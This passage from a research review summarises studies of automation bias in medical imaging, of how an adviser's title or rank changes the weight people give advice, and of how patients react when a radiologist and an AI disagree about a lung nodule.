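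A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, found almost the same gradient. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all chose the correct category about 80% of the time, so an observer who saw only those cases could not have told the groups apart. When it was wrong, they chose the correct category 20%, 25% and 46% of the time, respectively. The same rough division gives ratios of 1.0, 1.3 and 2.6.

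Real software can have the same effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read brain scans on which commercial software had marked harmless vessels as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these spots as certainly harmless without the marks but only 23% with them, and the marks raised the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended from 9 to 21. Very experienced readers rated 63% as certainly harmless either way. The study had only three readers at each level of experience. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found a smaller gap between students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6% with wrong feedback, and qualified radiographers, whose accuracy fell by 4.3%.

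Two radiologists in the aneurysm study also said that legal worries would lead them to order follow-up for a spot the software had marked, even when they doubted it was an aneurysm. An observer who took such an order as agreement with the software would misread the radiologist's opinion.

### Studies in which experts did no better

Two studies of endoscopy go against this pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 4 experts and 18 non-experts to look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. A final answer counts here as contradicting the AI if one of the two was right and the other wrong. The experts contradicted the AI 60 times and were right 14 times (23%), while the non-experts contradicted it 160 times and were right 41 times (26%). The likelihood ratios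 are about 1.7 and 2.0, so expertise gave no advantage. However, the study had very few experts, and they averaged fifteen years in practice compared with ten for the non-experts, a much smaller gap than between a professor and a junior resident. Still, a hospital would call these doctors experts, and their disagreements with the AI were weak evidence that it was wrong.

The second study, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), had 10 expert and 11 non-expert endoscopists classify growths in 504 colonoscopy videos. Wrong AI advice cut the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis to 0.45 times their unaided level, and the non-experts' odds to 0.63 times. Right advice helped the experts slightly less than the non-experts. The experts were also more willing to accept a wrong label of "adenoma", a growth that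 can turn into cancer. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that they were being careful, presumably because removing a harmless growth is a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous one. If so, an expert's acceptance partly reflects a view about risk and tells an observer less about whether the AI classified the growth correctly.

Confidence was more useful for comparing one doctor's verdicts with each other than for comparing doctors. In the colonoscopy study, endoscopists' unaided diagnoses were right 85% of the time when their confidence was very high and 64% when it was very low, and confidence predicted accuracy among both experts and non-experts. But the experts were less confident on average than the non-experts. In the Barrett's study, the experts were more confident, whether or not they performed better. An observer can reasonably give a rejection less weight when the doctor doubts it,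 but she shouldn't assume that the more confident of two doctors is the better judge of the AI.

### What the wider literature says about expertise

Across a broader set of studies, experience predicts doctors' trust in AI more reliably than it predicts how well they use it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies, 34 of which examined expertise. Four of the five that measured attitudes found experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful. Of the ten that measured clinicians' behavior, five found experts followed AI less often than non-experts and five found no clear relationship. Only two reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in particular.

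That last finding matters most to an observer. A senior doctor who distrusts all software will reject more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones, so her rejections may be no better evidence than a junior's. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* reports that junior radiologists changed 30% of their diagnoses after seeing a language model's suggestion and seniors changed 21%, but these figures don't measure how often either group was right to keep its original diagnosis.

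The review also excluded every study with fewer than 30 participants, because results from such small groups are weak evidence about clinicians in general. The rule is sensible, but the Seoul, Singapore, aneurysm and endoscopy studies are all smaller than that. Studies large enough to compare types of doctor seldom count right and wrong rejections, and most of the studies that do allow such a count have only a handful of doctors at each rank.

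Studies also define "junior" differently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis on finding lung nodules in CT scans, concludes that inconsistent definitions rule out a reliable comparison of junior and senior readers. It found only one study that measured the benefit of AI for senior readers separately. The chest scan case involves this same task, so the lung physician has no good published figure for either the junior or the senior version of the radiologist.

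Measured skill may be a better guide than any of these labels. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analysed 227 radiologists and found that AI raised their accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and so did better calibrated ones, meaning those whose stated probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. A hospital can measure both qualities, which job titles don't show. However, the study looked at how much radiologists gained from AI, and one who gains little may still be very good at spotting its errors.

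Evidence from everyday practice is harder to interpret because the correct answer is often unknown. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed patients whose radiologist had rejected the software's flag for a clot in the lung. On later scans, the radiologist and the software agreed in 65% of cases that there was no clot and in 31% that there was one. The 31% may differ from the share of rejections that were wrong, because a clot can form or dissolve between scans and doctors are more likely to order another scan for a patient who still worries them.

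## Experiments on advisers' titles and other people's verdicts

To learn how much weight people give a senior doctor's rejection, a researcher would have to show them a rejection and change only the rank of the person who made it. Psychologists have more often changed only an adviser's title.

### Titles on advice

Önkal, Gönül and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*, credit persuasion research of the early 1950s with first finding that experts' advice has more influence, and mention a few studies that found the opposite. Their own experiments distinguish believing an adviser because of status, which they call presumed credibility, from believing one because the listener has seen the adviser's record of accuracy, which they call experienced credibility.

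To test status, they asked 93 business students in Ankara to forecast the prices of 12 unnamed stocks. The students then saw someone else's forecast and could revise their own. One group read that this advice came from a well-known financial analyst, another that it came from a taxi driver, and a third read nothing about its source. Turkish taxi drivers often discuss the economy with passengers, so the second label was less strange than it may seem. All three groups got the same advice, but they gave it an average weight of 0.50 when it was labelled as the analyst's, 0.27 when it was labelled as the taxi driver's and 0.43 when it had no label.

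The difference between the analyst and the taxi driver was statistically significant, but neither label differed significantly from no label. Since anonymous advice had almost as much influence as the analyst's, a low title may reduce an adviser's influence more than a high title increases it. Önkal and colleagues suggest that people assume what they hear is true until they have a reason to doubt it.

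These weights give a rough idea of what rank might do in the chest scan case. Suppose the flag leaves the lung physician 60% sure that the spot is a nodule, and the radiologist who rejected it would put the chance at 10%. The physician would end at 35% if the radiologist's opinion got the analyst's weight, at about 39% if it got the unlabelled adviser's, and at about 47% if it got the taxi driver's. A first-year resident is much better qualified to read a scan than a taxi driver is to forecast stock prices, so the difference between a resident and a specialist is probably smaller than the 12 points between the taxi driver and the analyst.

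In the experiment on records, 107 other students first looked at 12 stocks and their actual later prices. One group also saw forecasts that missed by 3% on average, another saw forecasts that missed by 15%, and a third saw no forecasts. All of them then received the same advice, of middling quality, on 12 new stocks. Students who had seen the accurate record changed their own forecasts by 4.4% on average, compared with 2.9% after the inaccurate record and 2.8% after no record. Compared with no record, an accurate one therefore increased the adviser's influence, but an inaccurate one did not measurably reduce it.

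Two further experiments gave the adviser both a title and a record. Non-experts tended to give the title little weight when the record was good, but professionals responded to both. If doctors behave like those professionals, a specialist's rank would still influence the lung physician after the hospital told her how often each radiologist's rejections were upheld.

Önkal and colleagues also describe earlier research in which an adviser's confidence affected whether people accepted the advice more than accuracy, trust or a previous relationship did. Confident advisers lost that advantage when listeners could see that the advice had been wrong. A resident who rejects a flag in firm language might therefore have as much influence as a hesitant specialist, at least until someone checks whether the resident was right. An experiment on rank would have to keep the wording of the rejection the same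 across ranks.

### How the human's label changes the verdict on machines

How experiments describe the human adviser also helps explain why some find algorithm aversion and others appreciation. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that studies reporting aversion usually compared the algorithm with a well-qualified person, such as a physician or financial expert, while studies reporting appreciation mostly compared it with another participant.

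They then produced both results themselves. Online workers answered questions such as what percentage of purple a mixed colour contained, saw a suggestion, and answered again. The suggestion was always the person's own first answer plus or minus 6 to 9 points, so its quality didn't depend on its supposed source. In the first experiment, the human adviser was another online worker and the machine was an "Artificial Intelligence System" with an impressive name. Both had supposedly outscored most people in an earlier study. The machine's suggestions had a weight of 0.57 and the human's 0.45. In the second experiment, the human advisers were a group of experienced experts, and the algorithm combined several online workers' answers. The experts' suggestions had a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45.

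A third experiment compared three human descriptions with three machine descriptions.

| Human adviser | Weight | Machine adviser | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 | Named AI system | 0.61 |
| High-scoring online worker | 0.41 | Algorithm built from workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Randomly chosen person | 0.44 | Randomly chosen computer | 0.56 |

The weights differed by up to 0.28 among the humans and up to 0.10 among the machines. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the differences between the experts and each of the other two humans were significant. Ratings of the advisers' competence accounted for the differences in influence, which suggests that people responded to apparent skill. If the same holds in a hospital, a description of the radiologist could affect the physician more than a description of the software.

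The samples were small, though. Hou and Jung recruited 408 people for the third experiment and kept 129 after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave unusable answers. Their "expert" label also combined experience, expertise and group membership, so their results don't show what would happen if a hospital described the same person as a junior or a senior resident.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested source labels on 265 physicians, of whom 138 were radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each looked at eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all of it, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher when they thought a radiologist had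 written it, which is roughly half the difference between their ratings of right and wrong advice. The other physicians showed no significant preference.

The label didn't significantly change either group's diagnoses. Radiologists who thought less of the supposed AI advice were about as likely to follow it, even when it was wrong. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong. An experiment that asked the lung physician only to rate the flag might therefore find that rank affected her rating, even if it didn't affect whether she ordered another scan.

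A follow-up by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice*, did not find the lower ratings for AI. It analysed 222 physicians and used only correct advice. The label made no significant difference to how either group rated the advice, and radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses, on a seven-point scale, when they thought the advice came from an AI. The absence of wrong advice doesn't easily explain the change, because radiologists in the first experiment gave lower ratings even to correct AI advice. Attitudes may have shifted, or one of the two results may be due to chance.

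More recent work outside medicine still finds that people say they trust AI less. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed programmers who review proposed changes to software. About 65% reported lower initial trust in changes written by AI than in those written by humans, 24% reported equal trust and 11% reported higher trust. The gap was only slightly smaller among reviewers who had seen more AI-written changes. But these are opinions about AI's work in general, and given Gaube's first experiment, we shouldn't assume they determine which changes a reviewer accepts.

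In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a human or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts deferred more to the AI, and their revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark than when the score was attributed to a human. When the score was too lenient, the attribution made no detectable difference. The experts credited the AI with more ability and responsibility in the harsh case, which statistically explained over half of the effect. So when an observer sees an expert accept an AI score, that acceptance can partly reflect the expert's deference to AI.

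### From a title on advice to a verdict on advice

In most of these experiments the adviser holds the title, but in the chest scan case the software gives the advice and the title belongs to the radiologist who rejects it. If people give a specialist's word more weight, a specialist's rejection will probably lower their belief in the flag more than a resident's will. The title experiments support that inference only if the physician treats the rejection as evidence about the flag. If she instead attributes it to the specialist's well-known dislike of the software, higher rank could make the rejection less damaging to the AI.

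A verdict also contains less information than advice. A student who sees an analyst's forecast knows how far it is from her own, but a physician who reads "rejected" doesn't know whether the radiologist thought a nodule very unlikely or only a little less likely than the software did. The radiologist had also seen the software's flag before deciding, so the physician can't treat the verdict as independent of the flag.

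A reviewer's acceptance of an AI recommendation may have little effect on observers, whoever the reviewer is. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgement and oversight. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When told how accurate each source was, people made more use of the more accurate ones, whatever their type. These findings fit the theoretical result that an acceptance should usually change an observer's estimate only a little. However, participants received a single piece of combined advice, and the experiment didn't vary who had overseen the algorithm or whether that person had agreed with it.

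In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) gave 804 people investment recommendations in which an algorithm and human experts contradicted each other. People who already had a favourable view of either source were more inclined to follow it. This is a correlation, because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, but it suggests that two physicians who read the same rejection of an AI recommendation could draw different conclusions if they started with different opinions of the software. The researchers didn't vary the experts' rank, and the experts gave a competing recommendation rather than a verdict on the algorithm's.

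One older experiment varied both a verdict and a personal characteristic of the person who gave it. Penn State's *AI advice as influential as humans', but positive crowd opinion still overpowers* reports that 353 people saw a website with a human or AI expert's positive or negative opinion of a business profile photo, along with feedback from other users. Human and AI experts were equally influential, but a negative expert opinion lost influence when other users liked the photo. A human expert's negative opinion tended to be more influential when the expert's national origin was similar to the participant's than when the expert's country was unknown.

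In this experiment, the influence of a negative verdict depended on who gave it and on what everyone else thought. A radiologist who rejects a flag from software the whole department likes may be in a similar position to the expert who disliked a popular photo. But nationality is different from rank, and judging a photo has no correct answer, whereas a later scan could confirm whether the radiologist was right.

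### Second opinions and colleagues' past decisions

Experiments on second opinions are closer to this report's question, because people see an AI recommendation and learn whether somebody else disagrees with it. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online workers to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw an AI model's answer for each review, and some also saw the answer of another worker, chosen at random.

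In the first experiment, with 428 people, these second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Both effects were stronger when the peers disagreed with the AI more often. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy didn't change significantly, although people took longer and felt more confident in their correct decisions. Lu and colleagues think the main problem was how often peers disagreed with the AI when it was right. The junior's rejections in the invented example are weak evidence for the same reason.

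In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants read that the second opinion came from human peers and others that it came from another AI model. The results were similar either way, so people seem to have responded mainly to the disagreement itself. This is the best evidence against a large effect of rank, but it is limited. Neither label suggested special skill, and the difference between an unknown online worker and an AI model has little to do with the difference between a resident and a consultant. Almost anyone can also judge the tone of a film review without help, whereas a physician who is less skilled than a radiologist at reading chest CTs has to rely more on the radiologist's credentials.

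The peers in these experiments also formed their opinions without seeing the AI's answer, so participants had no reason to wonder whether a peer had weighed its advice carefully or ignored it. In a final experiment with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed less wrong AI advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the peers agreed with the AI relatively often. An observer who looks up a colleague's verdict because she already has doubts may use it better than one who sees every verdict automatically.

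*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison among intensive care doctors, but without putting colleagues' advice in direct conflict with the AI's. In the study, 86 doctors prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For some patients, they saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw the AI's recommended doses, those doses with an explanation, or a chart of the doses other doctors had given similar patients.

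| Extra information | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.007 |

AI advice also significantly changed doses of the blood pressure drug, and information about peers did not. But the tests compared each kind of information with no information, not with each other, and a change of 70 is not much smaller than one of 90. The AI also gave one exact dose, which is easier to copy than the range shown in the chart. Nagendran and colleagues accept that the two kinds of suggestion aren't directly comparable.

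The chart showed what doctors had done for past patients, but not whether they had followed any AI, and no doctor saw it together with the AI's dose. After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful it would be to see both. Trainees gave an average rating of 2.98 out of 5, and consultants gave 2.39. So the observer's rank might matter as well as the reviewer's, with junior observers more interested in what other doctors think. But the doctors were rating a hypothetical display, and their years of experience had almost no relation to how closely they followed the AI.

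A small study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what doctors think when they see other doctors' choices. Twenty-five intensive care fellows, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, talked through difficult sepsis cases while using various AI displays. Some displays showed how often earlier clinicians had given each treatment to similar patients.

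One fellow planned to stop fluids and give a drug that removes fluid from the body, but saw that almost nobody had done that and began looking for another way to deal with the excess fluid. The researchers explicitly observed such second thoughts in four cases. Another fellow was reassured that most doctors had done what he or she was leaning toward. In one case, everyone who saw that most clinicians had avoided blood pressure drugs chose fluids.

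Others dismissed the majority. One thought earlier doctors had acted because they felt they had to do something, when waiting would have been better. When the records showed no agreement, some fellows concluded that there was no single right answer and felt free to choose. The study doesn't show how common each reaction is, since only five or six fellows saw each display with any one case. The earlier clinicians were also anonymous. A fellow might hesitate more to dismiss the head of the unit, but Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test that.

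### Whether a superior's example counts for more

People may also learn about AI from what others around them usually do, which researchers call social proof. They call a group's usual behaviour a descriptive norm. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, cite two earlier studies. In *Why trust an algorithm?*, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018) found that seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. Bogard and Shu (2022), in *Algorithm aversion and the aversion to counter-normative decision procedures*, found that aversion to an algorithm could turn into appreciation when using it was the norm. As Kornowicz and colleagues describe them, neither result shows whose example people follow.

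Kornowicz and colleagues tested that directly, in the only experiment described here that varies organisational rank. They asked 245 people in Britain to imagine that they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis, for which they could get help from an AI tool or a senior analyst. Before deciding, they saw what their superior usually did in half of the versions, and what their colleagues usually did in the other half. This was using the AI tool in some versions and asking the analyst in others. Participants then read which option they had chosen and that the client was disappointed with the report, and rated their regret on a five-point scale.

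| What the new employee did | What others usually did | Regret after observing a superior | Regret after observing colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI tool | Asked the analyst | 4.30 | 4.33 |
| Used the AI tool | Used the AI tool | 4.01 | 3.82 |
| Asked the analyst | Used the AI tool | 3.42 | 3.10 |
| Asked the analyst | Asked the analyst | 3.28 | 3.13 |

Using AI raised regret by 0.89 points on average, and going against the norm raised it by 0.25. The extra regret from using AI was about half a point smaller when AI was the norm, but it did not reverse completely, as it had in Bogard and Shu's experiments. Some of those experiments involved medicine or sports bets, where a bad outcome may hurt more.

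Observing a superior instead of colleagues raised regret by 0.16 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.106). This doesn't show that rank has no effect, because the 95% confidence interval, from about −0.03 to 0.36, includes both zero and effects larger than that of breaking the norm. Kornowicz and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect medium-sized effects.

The averages give one reason to doubt that the superior's example made the norm stronger. A stronger norm should increase regret among people who broke it and, if anything, reduce regret among those who followed it. But in a simple average of the differences in the table, regret after observing a superior was 0.15 higher among people who broke the norm and 0.17 higher among those who followed it. If observing a superior had any effect, it seems to have made people feel slightly worse about failing, whatever they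 had chosen.

Kornowicz et al. offer some explanations for the lack of a clear difference. The superior and the colleagues may have seemed too similar, since the story gave few details about the superior's status. It also described what the superior did, but not whether the superior would approve of the employee's choice. People also tend to follow those who resemble them, which favors the colleagues. The paper cites earlier research in which newcomers sometimes conformed more to low-ranking colleagues than to high-ranking ones.

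Regret is also very different from belief in an AI recommendation. Participants learned about a general habit of using AI or asking an analyst. They never saw a superior accept or reject a particular AI answer, and nobody asked them whether the AI's advice was right. Someone can regret using a tool because the choice will be hard to explain to the boss and still think its analysis was sound. In their written answers, participants who had used the AI more often mentioned its speed and convenience or not wanting to bother an expert, while some who had asked the analyst against the norm blamed the analyst. These comments are mostly about justifying a choice after it went wrong, a concern that a physician reading a colleague's rejection of AI advice may not have.

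### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary both a reviewer's rank and their verdict, then measure belief in the AI's recommendation, but several do part of this.

| Experiment | What people saw or read about | Did the human's rank vary? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | An AI answer and an independent second opinion | No | Whether people followed the AI |
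| Nagendran and colleagues | An AI dose or other doctors' past doses | No | The dose prescribed |
| Kornowicz and colleagues | Others' usual choice between AI and an analyst | Yes | Regret after a bad outcome |
| Cillo and colleagues | Advice from a system with human oversight | No | Expected accuracy and use of the advice |
| Pal and colleagues | Contradictory advice from an algorithm and experts | No | Intention to follow each |
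| Kim and colleagues | An AI that caught a human adviser's errors | No | Trust in the adviser and in the AI |

Lu's second experiment would be the easiest to adapt. The second opinion would have to come from someone who was labelled a "first-year resident" or "consultant" and who had seen the AI's answer before accepting or rejecting it. A further group would see the AI's answer with no verdict, as a baseline. Suppose people believed the answer less after a consultant's rejection than after a resident's. Without the baseline, a researcher couldn't tell whether the consultant's rejection had lowered their belief or the resident's had raised it. A resident's rejection could well raise belief among observers who think residents are usually wrong to overrule the software.

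The labels would also have to separate seniority from expertise. Including the general radiologist who runs a department and the younger chest specialist from the earlier example would show which reviewer has more influence. Another version of the experiment could list each reviewer's past accuracy, to test whether rank still matters to doctors who know it, as it did to the professionals in Önkal's experiment.

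Such an experiment would need about 385 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in the weight of advice between a senior's and a junior's rejection. This assumes that each doctor judges one case and that the answers vary as much as those in Hou and Jung's third experiment, where the standard deviation was about 0.35. Testing whether rank matters more for rejections than for acceptances would take about 1,500 doctors to detect a difference of the same size. For comparison, Gaube's first experiment recruited 265 physicians. Having each doctor judge several cases would reduce the number required, but a doctor who sees the same kind of rejection under different titles may guess what the researchers are testing.

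## Experiments with patients and the public

If the hospital releases its records online, the patient with the spot on the lung may read the flag and the rejection before the lung physician does. Few patients can read a scan, so they have to rely on the doctor or the software. In surveys, most respondents who give an opinion say they would trust the doctor over the software. But in the experiment most like the chest scan case, about half of the participants chose the test that the AI recommended and the radiologist didn't.

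### A radiologist who recommends less than the AI

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine they had been screened for lung cancer with a CT scan. Each person read one of four versions of the results. In two versions, a radiologist, either alone or in agreement with an AI, found a 7 mm nodule, put the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and recommended another scan in six months. In the other two, the radiologist and the AI disagreed. One reached that same conclusion, while the other measured the nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5% to 15% and recommended immediate PET-CT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer.

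Participants then chose which test they would have, said how far they agreed with the radiologist's recommendation, and rated the radiologist.

| What participants read | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) | Chose the radiologist's recommendation | Chose immediate PET-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63% | 37% |
| AI and radiologist: both low risk | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63% | 37% |
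| AI: low risk; radiologist: higher risk | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64% | 64% |
| AI: higher risk; radiologist: low risk | 4.01 | 6.82 | 48% | 52% |

The last version is the closest to the chest scan case. In that version, agreement was 0.56 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) lower than when the radiologist worked alone, and the rating was about 0.3 standard deviations lower. The other three versions, in which the radiologist worked alone, agreed with the AI, or recommended more than the AI did, didn't differ significantly from each other.

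These are opinions of the radiologist, and Madanay and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they believed the AI. Participants' choice of test is a better clue to that. When neither source recommended PET-CT, 37% of people wanted it anyway. Demand rose by 15 percentage points, to 52%, when only the AI recommended it, and by 27 points when only the radiologist did. People gave the radiologist more weight, but the AI's recommendation still raised demand when the radiologist had in effect rejected it.

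The experiment had no version in which the AI recommended PET-CT and no radiologist had looked at the scan, so we can't tell how much the radiologist's disagreement reduced belief in the AI. If 70% of people would have chosen PET-CT based on the AI's recommendation alone, the disagreement lowered that share by 18 points, but if only 55% would have, it made almost no difference.

The people who sided with the AI weren't unreasonable, since they had no information about the accuracy of either source. Someone who gave the two estimates equal weight would put the risk of cancer at about 6%, within the range that called for immediate testing in the scenario.

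### Why the direction of a disagreement matters

Medical maximizers want every test and treatment available, while medical minimizers prefer to wait unless care is clearly necessary. Madanay and colleagues used two questions to sort their participants, and classed 40% as maximizers, 19% as minimizers and the rest as neutral.

When the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, agreement among maximizers, who like tests, was 0.82 points higher than among neutral participants, and agreement among minimizers, who don't, was 0.43 points lower. These opposite reactions weren't visible in the average. When the radiologist recommended less testing, maximizers' agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of neutral participants, but minimizers' was only 0.14 points higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

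Madanay and colleagues suggest two reasons for the minimizers' reaction. They may have thought the AI more accurate and deferred to it in both directions, or the mention of a higher cancer risk may have made even them want a test. The data don't show which explanation is right, but the versions without a disagreement give the second some support. Most people in those versions accepted the advice to wait six months. People were reluctant to wait only when the AI had warned of a higher risk.

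The possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity. An unnecessary scan takes time and money and exposes the patient to some radiation, but a delayed cancer diagnosis can be fatal. A patient who thinks either source could be right has good reason to follow the more cautious recommendation, even if she trusts the radiologist more. Her choice of a PET-CT would then be weak evidence of her opinion of the software.

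This caution fits some of the evidence on accuracy. In the Singapore mammogram study, radiologists who reported cancer where the AI had flagged nothing were right much more often than those who dismissed one of its flags. Patients presumably don't know that, and would probably react the same way if the pattern were reversed.

Madanay and colleagues also warn that radiologists may feel pressure to agree with the AI or recommend more than it does, because patients may think less of them if they recommend less. If so, a radiologist agreeing with a flag is weaker evidence that the flag is right. A resident without an established reputation might feel this pressure more than a well-known specialist, but the researchers did not study radiologists in this experiment.

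### When the AI gives the second opinion

In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles and had an AI comment on a doctor's advice. They gave 135 American adults an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot that played a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered to consult an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

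Agreement between the doctor and the AI made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier. Disagreement made participants feel that the medical question was more uncertain, which reduced their trust in the doctor. Penn State's July 2026 press release on the study, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, instead says that disagreement made the doctor seem lazier. The release probably has this backwards, because the paper's abstract and the conference version, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust in Their Doctors?* (2025), both link laziness to agreement.

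The study is weak evidence about real doctors because the sample was small and the doctor, Dr. Alex, was a language model. According to Penn State, the benefits of agreement and the harms of disagreement appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex human-like, which more than half did. Disagreement also created more uncertainty among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

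Chen and colleagues studied trust in the doctor, while Juravle and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in artificial intelligence for medical diagnoses*, studied trust in the AI. Madanay and colleagues report that patients in the Juravle study trusted an AI more when its second opinion confirmed the doctor's diagnosis and less when it contradicted the diagnosis. The two studies suggest that a disagreement can reduce trust in both the doctor and the AI, which is sensible because patients know that at least one of them is wrong but can't tell which.

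In the experiments on academic advising and ultrasound scanning, participants saw the AI catch the human's mistakes and lost trust mainly in the human. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants gave advisers working without AI an average trust rating of 84.6 out of 100 if the adviser made no error and 63.9 if the adviser made one and then corrected it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) analysed the combined data from both experiments and found that errors reduced the average trust rating from 79 to 68.

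In the ultrasound experiment, when the AI monitored the scan automatically, participants rated its trustworthiness at 5.36 out of 7 if it caught errors and 5.14 if there were none to catch. When the technician had to ask for the AI's help, the ratings were 5.11 and 4.67. The effect wasn't significant in the combined data, but Kim and colleagues didn't directly test whether it was smaller than the effect on trust in the human. They also note that the AI was never wrong.

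In the ultrasound experiment, how the AI was involved also affected how expert the technician seemed. Averaged over good and bad performances, participants rated his expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when the AI monitored him automatically, 4.99 when he asked it for help, and 4.61 when he had no AI and checked a reference book. The last two ratings weren't significantly different. A few participants commented that asking the AI suggested inexperience, while others thought it was conscientious. The advising experiment showed no such differences in perceived expertise.

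Patients may judge a clinician's expertise partly by how they see the clinician work. A consultant who opens the software's output in front of a patient and then rejects it might seem less expert than one who mentions that a routine check raised a flag. An experiment on rank would have to keep this behaviour constant.

### How much a clinician's presence is worth

In the studies so far, patients have had a doctor's opinion and an AI's opinion to compare. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) examines how much they value having a clinician there at all. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. The researchers set each feature at random, so they can estimate how much one feature matters on average across variations in the others.

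In one experiment, 3,000 American adults imagined visiting a clinic with a rash. A booth would photograph the rash and an AI would suggest a diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of possible visits and chose one from each pair, which gave 36,000 visits to analyse. The visits differed in whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed compared with doctors, who had approved the AI, and what was known about its training data.

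The main result for each feature is the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that people choose a visit when that feature changes from its baseline to another value. An effect of 0.184 for a clinician's presence means that it raised that probability by 18.4 percentage points. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the published effects and the fact that people chose exactly half of all the visits they saw. It assumes that each version of a feature appeared equally often.

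| Feature of the visit | Effect, in percentage points | Share of such visits that people chose |
|---|---|---|
| No clinician present | baseline | 41% |
| Clinician present | 18.4 | 59% |
| AI worse than a general practitioner | baseline | 31% |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | 19.1 | 50% |
| AI about as good as a specialist | 24.8 | 56% |
| AI better than a specialist | 32.5 | 63% |

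Official approval mattered less. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prominent American hospital group, each added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, and that performing as well as a general practitioner mattered about as much as a clinician's presence. This is correct relative to their baseline, an AI worse than a general practitioner, but few hospitals would knowingly use one. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, improving it to a specialist's level adds only 5.7 points, and making it better than a specialist adds 13.4. A clinician's presence adds more than either. These are averages, so they don't show whether people still want a clinician as much when the AI is better than a specialist.

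In this experiment, "general practitioner" and "specialist" described only the AI, and the clinician had no rank and gave no verdict. Still, the 5.7 points roughly indicate how much more the public values a specialist's level of skill than a general practitioner's, at least for a rash. If people valued a human reviewer's skill in the same way, replacing a general practitioner with a specialist would matter less to them than having a reviewer at all. The difference between general practitioner and specialist could easily be larger for possible cancer.

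### A doctor's endorsement of AI

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing an endorsement. Participants imagined that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and that their primary care doctor offered them a choice between a specialist and a clinic where an AI would do the whole analysis. The study's main analysis covered 2,472 people.

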